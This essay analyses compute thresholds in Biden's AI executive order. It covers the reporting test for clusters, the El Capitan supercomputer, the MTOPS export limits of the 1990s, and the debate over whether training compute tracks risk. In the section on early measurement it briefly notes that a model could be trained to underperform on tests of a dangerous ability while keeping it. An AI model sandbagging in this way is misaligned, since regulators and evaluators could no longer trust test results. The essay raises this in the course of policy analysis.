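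Because the threshold refers to a "theoretical maximum," the owner can easily calculate a cluster's speed by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The result is the same whether the machines are busy or idle.

(The drafting is slightly careless. The order's model threshold applies above 10^26 operations, but the cluster threshold applies to a capacity "of" 10^20, which taken literally means exactly 10^20. The White House surely meant at least that much.)

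According to the Federal Register, BIS proposed in September 2024 to raise the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, specify that the maximum was "without sparsity", and drop the requirement of a single data center. It also corrected the drafting by writing "greater than" 10^20.

The first two changes would have narrowed the test and the third would have widened it. For example, if a company had 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips in each of two buildings 30 kilometers apart, each building would have a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so neither would meet Biden's test. Together they would have 1.2 × 10^20, and under BIS's version they would be one reportable cluster if the link between them were fast enough. BIS didn't explain the changes, but it may have dropped the single-data-center requirement because developers were starting to train models across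 several sites.

### Why the rule covered machines as well as models

BIS wanted to count any company that had "the computing hardware necessary" to build large models. Such a company might have no plans to build one, or might be a cloud provider whose customers do the training.

Machines are also easier to find than training runs, because a cluster has an address and an electricity bill, while a training run leaves behind a file. Ansari lists three properties that make computing attractive to regulators: it is detectable, because training needs physical infrastructure that uses a lot of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to the chips; and quantifiable.

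A list of clusters would also have helped officials check the reports on models. A cluster at the threshold can do at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter, or about 3.1 × 10^26 at 40% utilization. If its owner reported no large training run all year, officials would have had a reason to ask how the owner was using the cluster. There might have been an innocent explanation, such as training many small models or running finished ones for customers.

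A model could have met the reporting threshold even if the cluster used to train it did not. A company that trains for 100 days at 40% utilization needs a peak speed of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second to reach 10^26 operations. About 29,000 H100s can provide that speed, which is less than a third of the threshold for clusters.

### How many chips make a cluster

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

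10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips.

At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast, so about 50,500 chips are enough. Using the advertised speed with sparsity halves the number again, to about 25,000.

Biden's order doesn't specify the numerical precision at which to measure a cluster's speed. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the highest speed, but "for training AI" suggests excluding speeds that developers can't use for training. Together, the phrases favored the 8-bit speed by the end of 2024, because DeepSeek had trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. In October 2023, when Biden issued the order, a company could reasonably have used the 16-bit speed.

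The choice of numerical precision determined whether some clusters exceeded the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. In 2024, xAI opened a cluster in Memphis with about 100,000 H100s. Its capacity was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, about 1% below the threshold, and nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit precision.

A cluster needs even fewer of the newer chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, does roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so about 22,000 of them are enough.

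### El Capitan, a machine built for simulation

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons, unveiled the supercomputer El Capitan in November 2024, when Biden's order was still in force. The laboratory announced that El Capitan had reached 1.742 × 10^18 operations per second on Linpack, the standard benchmark for supercomputers, which made it the fastest system ever measured (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). Its theoretical peak was 2.79 × 10^18 operations per second.

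In a direct comparison, the peak speed of the world's fastest supercomputer was less than 3% of the threshold for reporting a computing cluster.

The comparison is misleading because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers. Physicists need that precision because a simulation can take millions of steps, and small rounding errors add up. Models can be trained with much less precise numbers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 main processors in El Capitan, all AMD MI300A chips. The table's figures are that number multiplied by the chip speeds on AMD's datasheet.

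| Type of arithmetic | One chip (trillion operations per second) | El Capitan (operations per second) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general | 61.3 | 2.7 × 10^18 | 3% |
| 64-bit, matrix multiplication | 122.6 | 5.5 × 10^18 | 5% |
| 16-bit | 980.6 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 44% |
| 8-bit | 1,961.2 | 8.7 × 10^19 | 87% |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,922.3 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 175% |

El Capitan is far below, slightly below or well above the threshold, depending on the row. With about 6,500 more chips, it would have exceeded the threshold at 8-bit precision even without sparsity.

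El Capitan meets the other conditions in Biden's test. Its machines are in one place, and their network, Slingshot 11, carries 200 gigabits per second on each link. *El Capitan*, a page of technical notes on the system, describes the layout as a "dragonfly", in which switches join machines into groups and further links join the groups, so the machines are transitively connected. BIS didn't specify whether its figure of 300 gigabits per second would have applied to a single link, which falls short of it, or to several links into the same machine added together, which would exceed it.

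### What "for training AI" does

One could argue that El Capitan is exempt because Livermore built it for "large-scale simulation and modeling". On this reading, "for training AI" describes a cluster's purpose, and a machine with a different purpose is exempt at any speed.

The other reading is that "for training AI" describes a kind of capacity, measured in operations per second. The test then depends on how fast El Capitan could train a model, whether or not anyone at Livermore wants to train one.

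The second reading is better. "For training AI" directly follows "computing capacity", and a "theoretical maximum" fits poorly with a test of what the owner does. The duty also covered any "potential" large-scale cluster, and an exemption based on purpose would have been hard to enforce because an owner can quickly change what a cluster is used for.

On the capacity reading, the phrase determines which row of the table applies. It rules out the 64-bit rows, since nobody trains large models at that precision, and probably the last row too, because developers mainly use sparsity to run finished models faster. That leaves El Capitan at 87% of the threshold. A slightly larger machine would have been reportable even if it was built for simulation.

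A report on El Capitan would have been almost pointless, since the federal government owns it and already knows its location. The question would have mattered more to a university or an oil company that bought similar equipment. BIS had described the companies above its thresholds as technology companies, so it doesn't seem to have expected many reports about scientific machines.

### Measuring computers in MTOPS

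Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, quoted the cluster test in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023) and asked "where the heck did this come from?" He argued that engineers know from experience that hard-coded limits age badly. To show how absurd such a rule would be, he imagined one from the early days of the microprocessor that capped processor speed.

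For more than a decade, the United States limited the speed of computers that Americans could freely sell abroad, though it never capped the speed of computers within the country.

The main worry was nuclear weapons. A country that has already tested them can use a fast computer to simulate explosions, which reduces the need for further tests. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the first international controls aimed at this problem to a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, the two countries that then made nearly all the world's supercomputers.

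American officials measured a computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In outline, the calculation had three steps:

1. Find the number of operations per second that each processor could do at its peak, in millions.
2. Adjust for the length of the numbers. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds.
3. Add the processors together, with a discount for each one after the first. If they shared memory, each additional processor counted as three-quarters.

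A processor that did a billion 64-bit operations per second therefore scored 1,000 MTOPS, and a computer with four of them scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250. The score was a theoretical peak, like the capacity in Biden's cluster test. The General Accounting Office (GAO), an investigative agency of Congress now called the Government Accountability Office, pointed out in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that the score did not measure a machine's actual performance on any particular task.

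### From 195 to 190,000

In 1992, the Commerce Department set the level for a high-performance computer at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and anyone exporting a faster one needed a license. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically impossible. The contested limits applied to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

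| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most destinations |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Most destinations |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (civilian buyers) or 2,000 (military buyers) | Tier 3 |
| July 1999, announced | 12,300 or 6,500 | Tier 3 |
| February 2000, announced | 20,000 (civilian buyers) | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | Tier 3 |
| January 2001, announced | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
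| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. That was at least 30 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992, and many of these desktops exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

In January 2001, the government removed the speed threshold for countries in the middle group. It merged them with Western Europe and Japan and let exporters send them computers of any speed without an individual license, according to the Department of Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

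### The Power Mac G4

The best-known product affected by these limits was a personal computer, the Power Mac G4. Apple introduced it at the end of August 1999 and advertised that it could do more than a billion floating-point operations per second. Its faster versions scored over 2,000 MTOPS. Apple announced that the government considered the machine a supercomputer and restricted its export to more than 50 countries. It also ran a television commercial in which tanks surrounded the computer while the narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon.

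Much of this was marketing, since the computer was not legally a weapon and anyone in the United States or Western Europe could buy one. Even in tier 3 countries, sales to civilian buyers didn't automatically need a license below 7,000 MTOPS. But under a 1997 law, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a license.

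In July 1999, President Bill Clinton told Congress that he was raising the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, well above the G4's performance. But the same law made him wait six months for the new level to take effect. Apple released the G4 during the wait, so the old level applied to it until early 2000.

### What the GAO found

GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) reported that the whole system was ineffective. The limits applied to individual machines, and a buyer could get around them by linking many slower ones. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for tier 3 countries was 28,000. A photograph in the report shows a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at Livermore had warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

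Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

The GAO also called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. At a 1997 meeting, government and industry specialists had found that MTOPS scores could differ from real systems' performance by a factor of two.

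Critics also objected to how officials chose the numbers. For the August 2000 limit, the administration asked the industry what it expected to sell in the next six months. Companies expected to sell, among other products, an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS, so the administration set the limit at 28,000. A limit set this way follows the market and has no particular connection to danger, though the method makes some sense, since a government can't do much about a product that companies make by the tens of thousands. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military uses for computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report to Congress covered only 22 and didn't assess what any of them meant for national security.

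The GAO collected a dozen alternatives, most of which did not address clusters, and endorsed none of them. Officials could count processors, though engineers disagreed about how to define one. They could use a benchmark such as Linpack, but the result changed with the operating system, and designers could tune their machines to it. They could also control any computer fast enough to appear on the list of the world's 500 most powerful, which would have made the limit rise automatically.

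Some people defended MTOPS, arguing that an imperfect measure was better than none and that officials could keep raising the limit. Officials raised it until few sales needed a license. In the 2000 fiscal year, the Department of Commerce approved 247 licenses for high-performance computers, worth $259.6 million. In 2005 it approved 13, worth nearly $4.4 million, according to a later Department of Commerce report.

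Repealing the control was harder than weakening it. Clinton supported ending it in January 2001 because he saw no meaningful measure to base it on, but the 1997 law required him to keep it. The House of Representatives voted down a repeal in 2003, by 217 to 207. The control also required inspectors to visit computers after delivery. In January 2002 an official testified that they were about 700 visits behind, and that the backlog included machines no longer fast enough to be controlled.

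### The weighted measure of 2006

In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a replacement called adjusted peak performance, and the United States switched to it in 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with 64 bits or more. The result is in weighted teraflops, which are trillions of operations per second multiplied by a weight for the type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suit scientific work, and 0.3 for all others. The first US limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a computer without vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second.

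Officials had switched from measuring a computer's general speed to measuring its speed at the kind of arithmetic that weapons designers use. The phrase "for training AI" similarly focuses Biden's cluster test on particular arithmetic, but of a different kind. El Capitan's speed is more than a million times the 2006 limit but only a few percent of Biden's threshold at the same precision. A chip that handled only 8-bit numbers would score zero on the 2006 measure, however good it was for training.

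### How far the comparison goes

The order avoided the worst mistake of the MTOPS system by applying its threshold to the combined speed of a cluster, so nobody could evade the threshold by connecting many small machines with a fast network. The remaining loophole was to split the machines between sites, and BIS proposed to close it.

Like the older supercomputer limits, the cluster threshold ages because it is a fixed speed. The number of chips needed to reach it fell from 101,000 to 22,000 with one generation of hardware and a change of numerical precision. But Biden made the threshold easier to change than Congress had made the supercomputer limits. The Secretary of Commerce could revise it without a six-month wait, and a later President could abolish it in a day.

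Home computers were far below the 10^20 operations per second required for a cluster to be reportable. A very good graphics card for a home computer does somewhat less than 10^15 low-precision operations per second. If home computers became a thousand times faster every decade, the rate at which the export limits rose between 1992 and 2002, a single machine would still take about 17 years to reach 10^20.

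The comparison is much weaker for the 10^26 threshold, which measures a completed computation. A computer's MTOPS score is the same whatever its owner does with it, so a faster generation of processors can push an entire product line over the limit at once, as happened to Apple. Reaching 10^26 operations requires running an enormous number of machines for weeks and paying for the electricity. That threshold also becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper, but it applies only to people who choose to run that much computation.

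A company could also lose a customer to a foreign competitor because of an outdated export limit, which is worse than having to file an unnecessary report. But the GAO's complaint about danger applies to both the export limit and the reporting threshold, because officials in 2000 and in 2023 set them just above the machines or models of the day without publishing evidence that the risk began there.

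## Does training compute track risk?

Regulators count operations because they cannot yet measure danger directly. The case for using the count as a stand-in rests on four claims:

- Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.
- More capable models can do more harm.
- A developer can calculate training compute before training ends, and outsiders can check it.
- A high threshold spares small developers.

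Heim and Koessler (2024) defend all four in *Training Compute Thresholds*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* does too, but Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't independent support.

Both papers treat training compute as a way to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as an "initial filter". The threshold would exclude the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and developers would have to test the rest. The test results would determine which precautions developers had to take. The law article similarly describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

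Such a filter can miss a dangerous model below the threshold (a false negative) or catch a harmless one above it (a false positive). How much each error matters depends on the legal duty that the threshold triggers. Under Biden's order, a false positive meant that a company had to file an unnecessary report, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that such paperwork is a small burden compared with the benefit of letting the government see who is building the leading models. The serious objections to Biden's threshold are therefore mostly about false negatives.

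### Does more compute make a model more capable?

The main evidence that training compute tracks risk comes from patterns called scaling laws. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Models with lower loss usually do better on practical tasks. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that larger models did worse on some tasks, at least until developers scaled them up further, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

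Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between a model's loss and its practical abilities is too weak to support a threshold. Regulators need to know when a model will be able to do something dangerous, but researchers have predicted specific abilities from scale poorly. Coding performance has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Many scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

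Her most striking examples are small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons use parameters, but the threshold counts operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took about a fifth as many operations as Falcon, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Llama is still the better model despite taking less compute, but comparing parameters exaggerates how much less.

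In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Controlling for developer and release date, they found that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 30% would therefore be expected to score about 49% with ten times the compute.

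Compute explained performance much better for the best models than for models in general. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even within one company, some models used compute about 40 times more efficiently than others. But Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the top-scoring models' performance to compute at the start of the period, and 88% at the end. This strengthens the case for a high threshold, which only has to identify models near the top.

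The 88% is probably too high, however. It describes GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues assumed took about 4 × 10^27 operations to train. That is some 60 times Epoch AI's estimate and 20 times the 2 × 10^26 implied by GPT-4.5's reported cost. In their regression, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B, the earlier leader, to GPT-4.5. It would account for roughly 60% of the improvement with Epoch AI's estimate and 75% with the cost-based one. The researchers also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the same uncertain source, and scale remained the largest source of progress among the best models.

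The evidence up to early 2025 supports the claim that compute predicts capability at the frontier, though less strongly than the headline figure suggests. The study excluded reasoning models, which do much of their computation after training.

### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models are riskier. People can misuse many capabilities, such as finding software flaws, and more users will depend on a capable model, so its failures matter more.

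One objection is that the operation count ignores how a developer has trained a model to behave. Hooker imagines two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A threshold treats them identically, although one presents far less risk. This is a fair criticism of the count as a measure of risk, but it has less force against a reporting rule. Biden's order deliberately covered models with safeguards and required developers to report test results, which could show the difference between two such models.

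Risk also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of people who want to cause harm, society's ability to cope with attacks, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Two models with equal capabilities could therefore carry different risks in different years. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes, but Heim and Koessler write that nobody has the data to say whether this outweighs the risk from people relying on them more.

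Other harms depend little on whether a model is at the frontier. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorize more of their training data, including private information, but Hooker notes that these problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. She thinks the thresholds direct attention toward speculative future risks and away from the models people actually use. Heim and Koessler agree that a compute threshold is the wrong tool for such harms. They would apply privacy and copyright rules to general-purpose models of every size and address discrimination partly through rules on particular uses, such as hiring.

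### Early measurement and the cost to small developers

Training compute is known earlier than a test result and is harder to manipulate. A company can train a model to do badly on a test for a dangerous ability while keeping that ability, but if it cuts compute without improving its methods, it will generally get a weaker model.

Hooker objects that a running total of training compute is hard to keep because models now pass between developers who each add some training. Heim and Koessler would avoid the problem by counting only pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that remeasuring the total for every modified version would burden many companies.

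The advice to count only pre-training compute was sensible in 2024 but is now outdated. That count is easy to make, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become much more important.

The claim about small developers depends on the price of compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, optimistically assuming that a company can rent an H100 for $1.80 an hour. A university laboratory or small start-up is unlikely to spend $70 million on one training run.

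But the price of computing keeps falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for chips used in machine learning, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $10 million after six years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold would burden a growing number of developers. Officials can raise the threshold to spare small companies, but this also exempts models that would once have been reportable, even if they are no safer than before.

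Some models need a lot of compute for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker gives the example of multilingual models, which need more compute for each language they cover. A company that adds fifty languages to a chatbot could cross the threshold without making it any better at hacking. A training run can also use a great deal of compute and still produce an unremarkable model.

The threshold for biological models may produce more false positives than the general one. Hooker writes that the models at or near 10^23 operations did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a biological threshold makes sense, because there is little research on scaling laws in biology and many more people can afford to build specialized tools.

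### How quickly old capabilities fall below the threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better training methods and network designs raise it, so a capability that once required 10^26 operations later requires fewer. A fixed threshold then misses models that have that capability, even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many test results into a single scale of capability and compared it with training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but the results for different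 model families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold improvement across the whole industry between their first and last periods, which is about 3.5-fold a year.

Suppose that in October 2023 a certain capability required exactly 10^26 operations. The table shows how many would be enough later.

| Date | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Compute needed, falling sixfold a year |
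|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| October 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, even the slower rate reduces the required compute to roughly what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the run would cost about $2.6 million at the slower rate or $320,000 at the faster one, and less if the price of computing falls.

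Officials gain only a little more time when a model is well above the threshold. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Another developer could match it with fewer than 10^26 operations about 17 months after its release at the threefold rate, or about ten months after at the sixfold rate.

These calculations assume steady progress, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from two changes. The move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, was by far the larger and accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. The benefit also depended on scale. An earlier estimate put the total improvement over a decade at 22,000-fold, but it could be as little as twentyfold for a model trained with only 10^16 operations.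 A regulator who lowered a threshold by a fixed fraction every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly far too lenient.

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency is a problem, but they don't think the threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. Society may learn to cope with a capability, or defenders may gain more from it than attackers. Lowering the threshold would also cover small companies and academics, who benefit from the same improvements in efficiency.

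The purpose of Biden's order was to give officials early notice of models more powerful than any then in use. If a small model matches Grok-3 in 2026, officials could already have known about the capability for more than a year from reports on Grok-3. On this view, a threshold can still serve its purpose when models below it gain old capabilities, as long as new capabilities first appear in models above it.

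By late 2026 that condition no longer held reliably, because Anthropic had advanced the frontier with some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Assuming the danger lies at the frontier, such a model is a false negative even for a rule meant to cover only frontier models.

### Distillation

Distillation can also produce false negatives. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes a teacher model above a threshold and a student model that is nearly as capable but stays below it. If a regulator counts only the compute used to train the student, the student is exempt.

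A model can look much more efficient if the compute used to train the model it was made from isn't counted. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell fiftyfold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The efficient model in the fiftyfold comparison is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which they list at 10^21.4 (about 2.5 × 10^21) operations. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training the result on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The usual formula gives about 2 × 10^21 operations for that last step alone. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations. If those counted too, Minitron would have used more compute than the older model it was compared with, and the fiftyfold reduction would disappear.

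The saving is real for Nvidia, which already had the larger model, but some of what looks like better training is the reuse of earlier training.

Fenwick points out that the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by also letting officials classify a model by its performance on benchmarks and other indicators. Biden's interim threshold had no such alternative. The order would still have applied to a teacher model above 10^26 operations if the developer was American, so officials could have learned about the most capable model in the family. They would have had no report on the student model, even if it was the version released to the public.

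### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

After pre-training, developers can improve a model through reinforcement learning or by letting it use more compute each time it runs. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, as do Heim and Koessler. Hooker considers leaving these improvements out of compute thresholds a major omission, but Heim and Koessler would account for them by setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They did not expect a small model to overtake models trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on large models.

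Later evidence partly supports both views. Epoch AI credits reasoning methods with a tenfold saving in pre-training, which falls within the range Heim and Koessler allowed for. But the American and European thresholds themselves differ by only a factor of ten, and Biden's order included no margin for a saving of that size.

Including reinforcement learning in the total, as California does, corrects only part of the error. If an operation used for reinforcement learning improves a model more than one used for pre-training, two models with the same total can have very different abilities.

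Inference compute is harder to include in a threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14. If the user has the model write 1,000 answers and keeps the best, the total rises to 2 × 10^17, and the result may be much better. The model's training compute is the same in both cases. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it.

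According to the same paper, however, more inference stops helping beyond certain plateaus, and a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more. Pushing past a plateau takes substantial research, so a lot of chips alone cannot make a small model arbitrarily capable.

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review by Ansari, examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

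Adding inference to the total would not solve this, because the total would then measure how much a model is used. The model in the example would reach 10^26 operations after writing 500 trillion tokens, even if all the text were harmless. A limit on the compute for each task would make more sense, but that compute depends on what users do with a model after release, which the developer can't report in advance.

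Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is hard to reconcile with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute was the main source of progress among the best models. They disagree partly because they cover different dates and models. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and when they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. "Determines" is too strong for any period they studied, and the relationship has probably weakened since. Even so, Ansari considers thresholds useful for pre-screening models.

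### Could a lower threshold include dangerous small models?

The obvious remedy for false negatives is a lower threshold. The best evidence about what that would involve comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a January paper from the research organization RAND.

Puri collected scores and sizes for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing needed to carry out campaigns like real cases of email fraud, voice-cloning fraud, disinformation and faked sexual images, using models with under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of these campaigns would run on consumer-grade hardware. He acknowledges that researchers have not fully proved that models this small are good enough for every campaign, but he cites an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter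 model was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

For comparison, Puri estimated the computing needed for five ordinary jobs: recognizing objects for a self-driving car, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, screening email for fraud, and training an ad recommender. He concludes that each takes more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt legitimate business and research.

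The word "each" doesn't fit his own numbers. He estimates that a day of call transcription takes 10^13 to 10^14 operations and a day of email screening takes 10^14 to 10^15. The disinformation campaign would take at least 10^16, given his assumptions about the length and number of posts and the usual two operations per parameter per token. Two of the five ordinary jobs therefore take fewer operations than the campaign. The protein and advertising jobs, at 10^17 to 10^19 operations, are mostly larger. His conclusion still holds, because harmful and ordinary uses overlap and no operation count separates them.

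Most of these figures measure the compute needed to run models, so they bear more directly on chip controls than on a training threshold, but a similar argument applies to training. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of the models in the study, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. A threshold that included it would have to be more than 4,000 times lower than 10^26. Hundreds of models had already exceeded even 10^23 by May 2025, so a threshold that low would catch a few kinds of risky model that 10^26 misses, but also hundreds of models that are presumably harmless.

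A defender of Biden's threshold can also say that it was meant for dangers such as biological weapons, not for fraud, which is already illegal whatever the size of the model. Puri accepts that limits on compute can restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. But he argues that serious damage does not always require much compute, since designing a deadly pathogen might take very little. If he is right, the threshold misses some of the dangers the order was written to address.

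### No consensus among researchers

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) found a "clear lack of consensus" on compute thresholds. Some researchers, including Heim and Koessler, consider them desirable if governments use them well. Others, including Hooker, consider compute a poor proxy and would avoid it. A third group would use it only alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

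The positions are closer than this makes them sound. Heim and Koessler don't want compute to settle which precautions a company must take, and Hooker would keep it as one part of an index that also includes tests for particular dangers. (She wrote her essay as head of the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*. The company has a commercial interest in the rules, but her proposal could have covered more models than Biden's threshold did.)

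They disagree mainly about what should come first. Hooker would rank each year's models by the index and examine the top 5% to 10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with it. Her rule would adjust to smaller and better models without anyone choosing a new number, and it would give regulators a predictable amount of work. But they would examine the same share of models however many were dangerous. The index also relies on test scores from existing models, so it could not have given the White House notice of planned training.

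## Does an operation count regulate ordinary mathematics?

Researchers mostly argue about how well training compute predicts danger. Some prominent investors and software executives made the more basic objection that a government counting arithmetic operations is regulating mathematics. Within days of Biden signing the executive order, critics on social media called it a limit on how much math Americans could do.

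The complaint can mean at least three things:

- The text of the order literally covers ordinary computation.
- A duty to report large computations will grow into limits on computation.
- Governments should not regulate mathematics at all.

The claim about the text is wrong, with one possible exception. The prediction about limits deserves much more serious consideration, and later events partly support it. The claim that mathematics should be off limits to regulation is too broad, though it draws on a good constitutional argument about publishing.

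### Who made the criticism

Sinofsky's Hardcore Software essay, from the week Biden signed the order, expresses the idea of "regulating mathematics" without using the phrase. Besides capping processor speed, his imaginary officials limit how large a number a chip can compute, because they worry that "electronic calculators" will do math faster than the best humans. They also notice that the biggest spreadsheets have 255 rows and make that the legal maximum, thinking nobody could understand a larger one. In fact, the number comes from the 8-bit integers in the hardware of the day.

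Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, put the complaint more bluntly. In May 2024 they went to Washington to raise their concerns with senior White House staff. They have described one exchange from that visit several times, and the official's reply differs between accounts.

- **July 2024.** Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reports Andreessen's first version, which he called "verbatim". Officials said they would "classify any area of math" that they thought was leading in a bad direction. Andreessen said he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra "being declared a state secret".
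- **January 2025.** In a New York Times interview, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, the reply is conditional. Officials had classified areas of physics during the Cold War, and would do the same for math or AI "if we need to".
- **February 2026.** In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz recalls telling an official that "you're just regulating math". The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.

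A plan to classify mathematics, a willingness to do it if necessary and a belief that it would be legal are quite different threats. In Horowitz's account, he introduced the word "math" himself, so the official was accepting an investor's description of AI policy. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), Andreessen found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", and they were a large part of why he endorsed Trump. A remark from May 2024 is poor evidence of what an order signed the previous October required, though Andreessen may well have reported the gist accurately.

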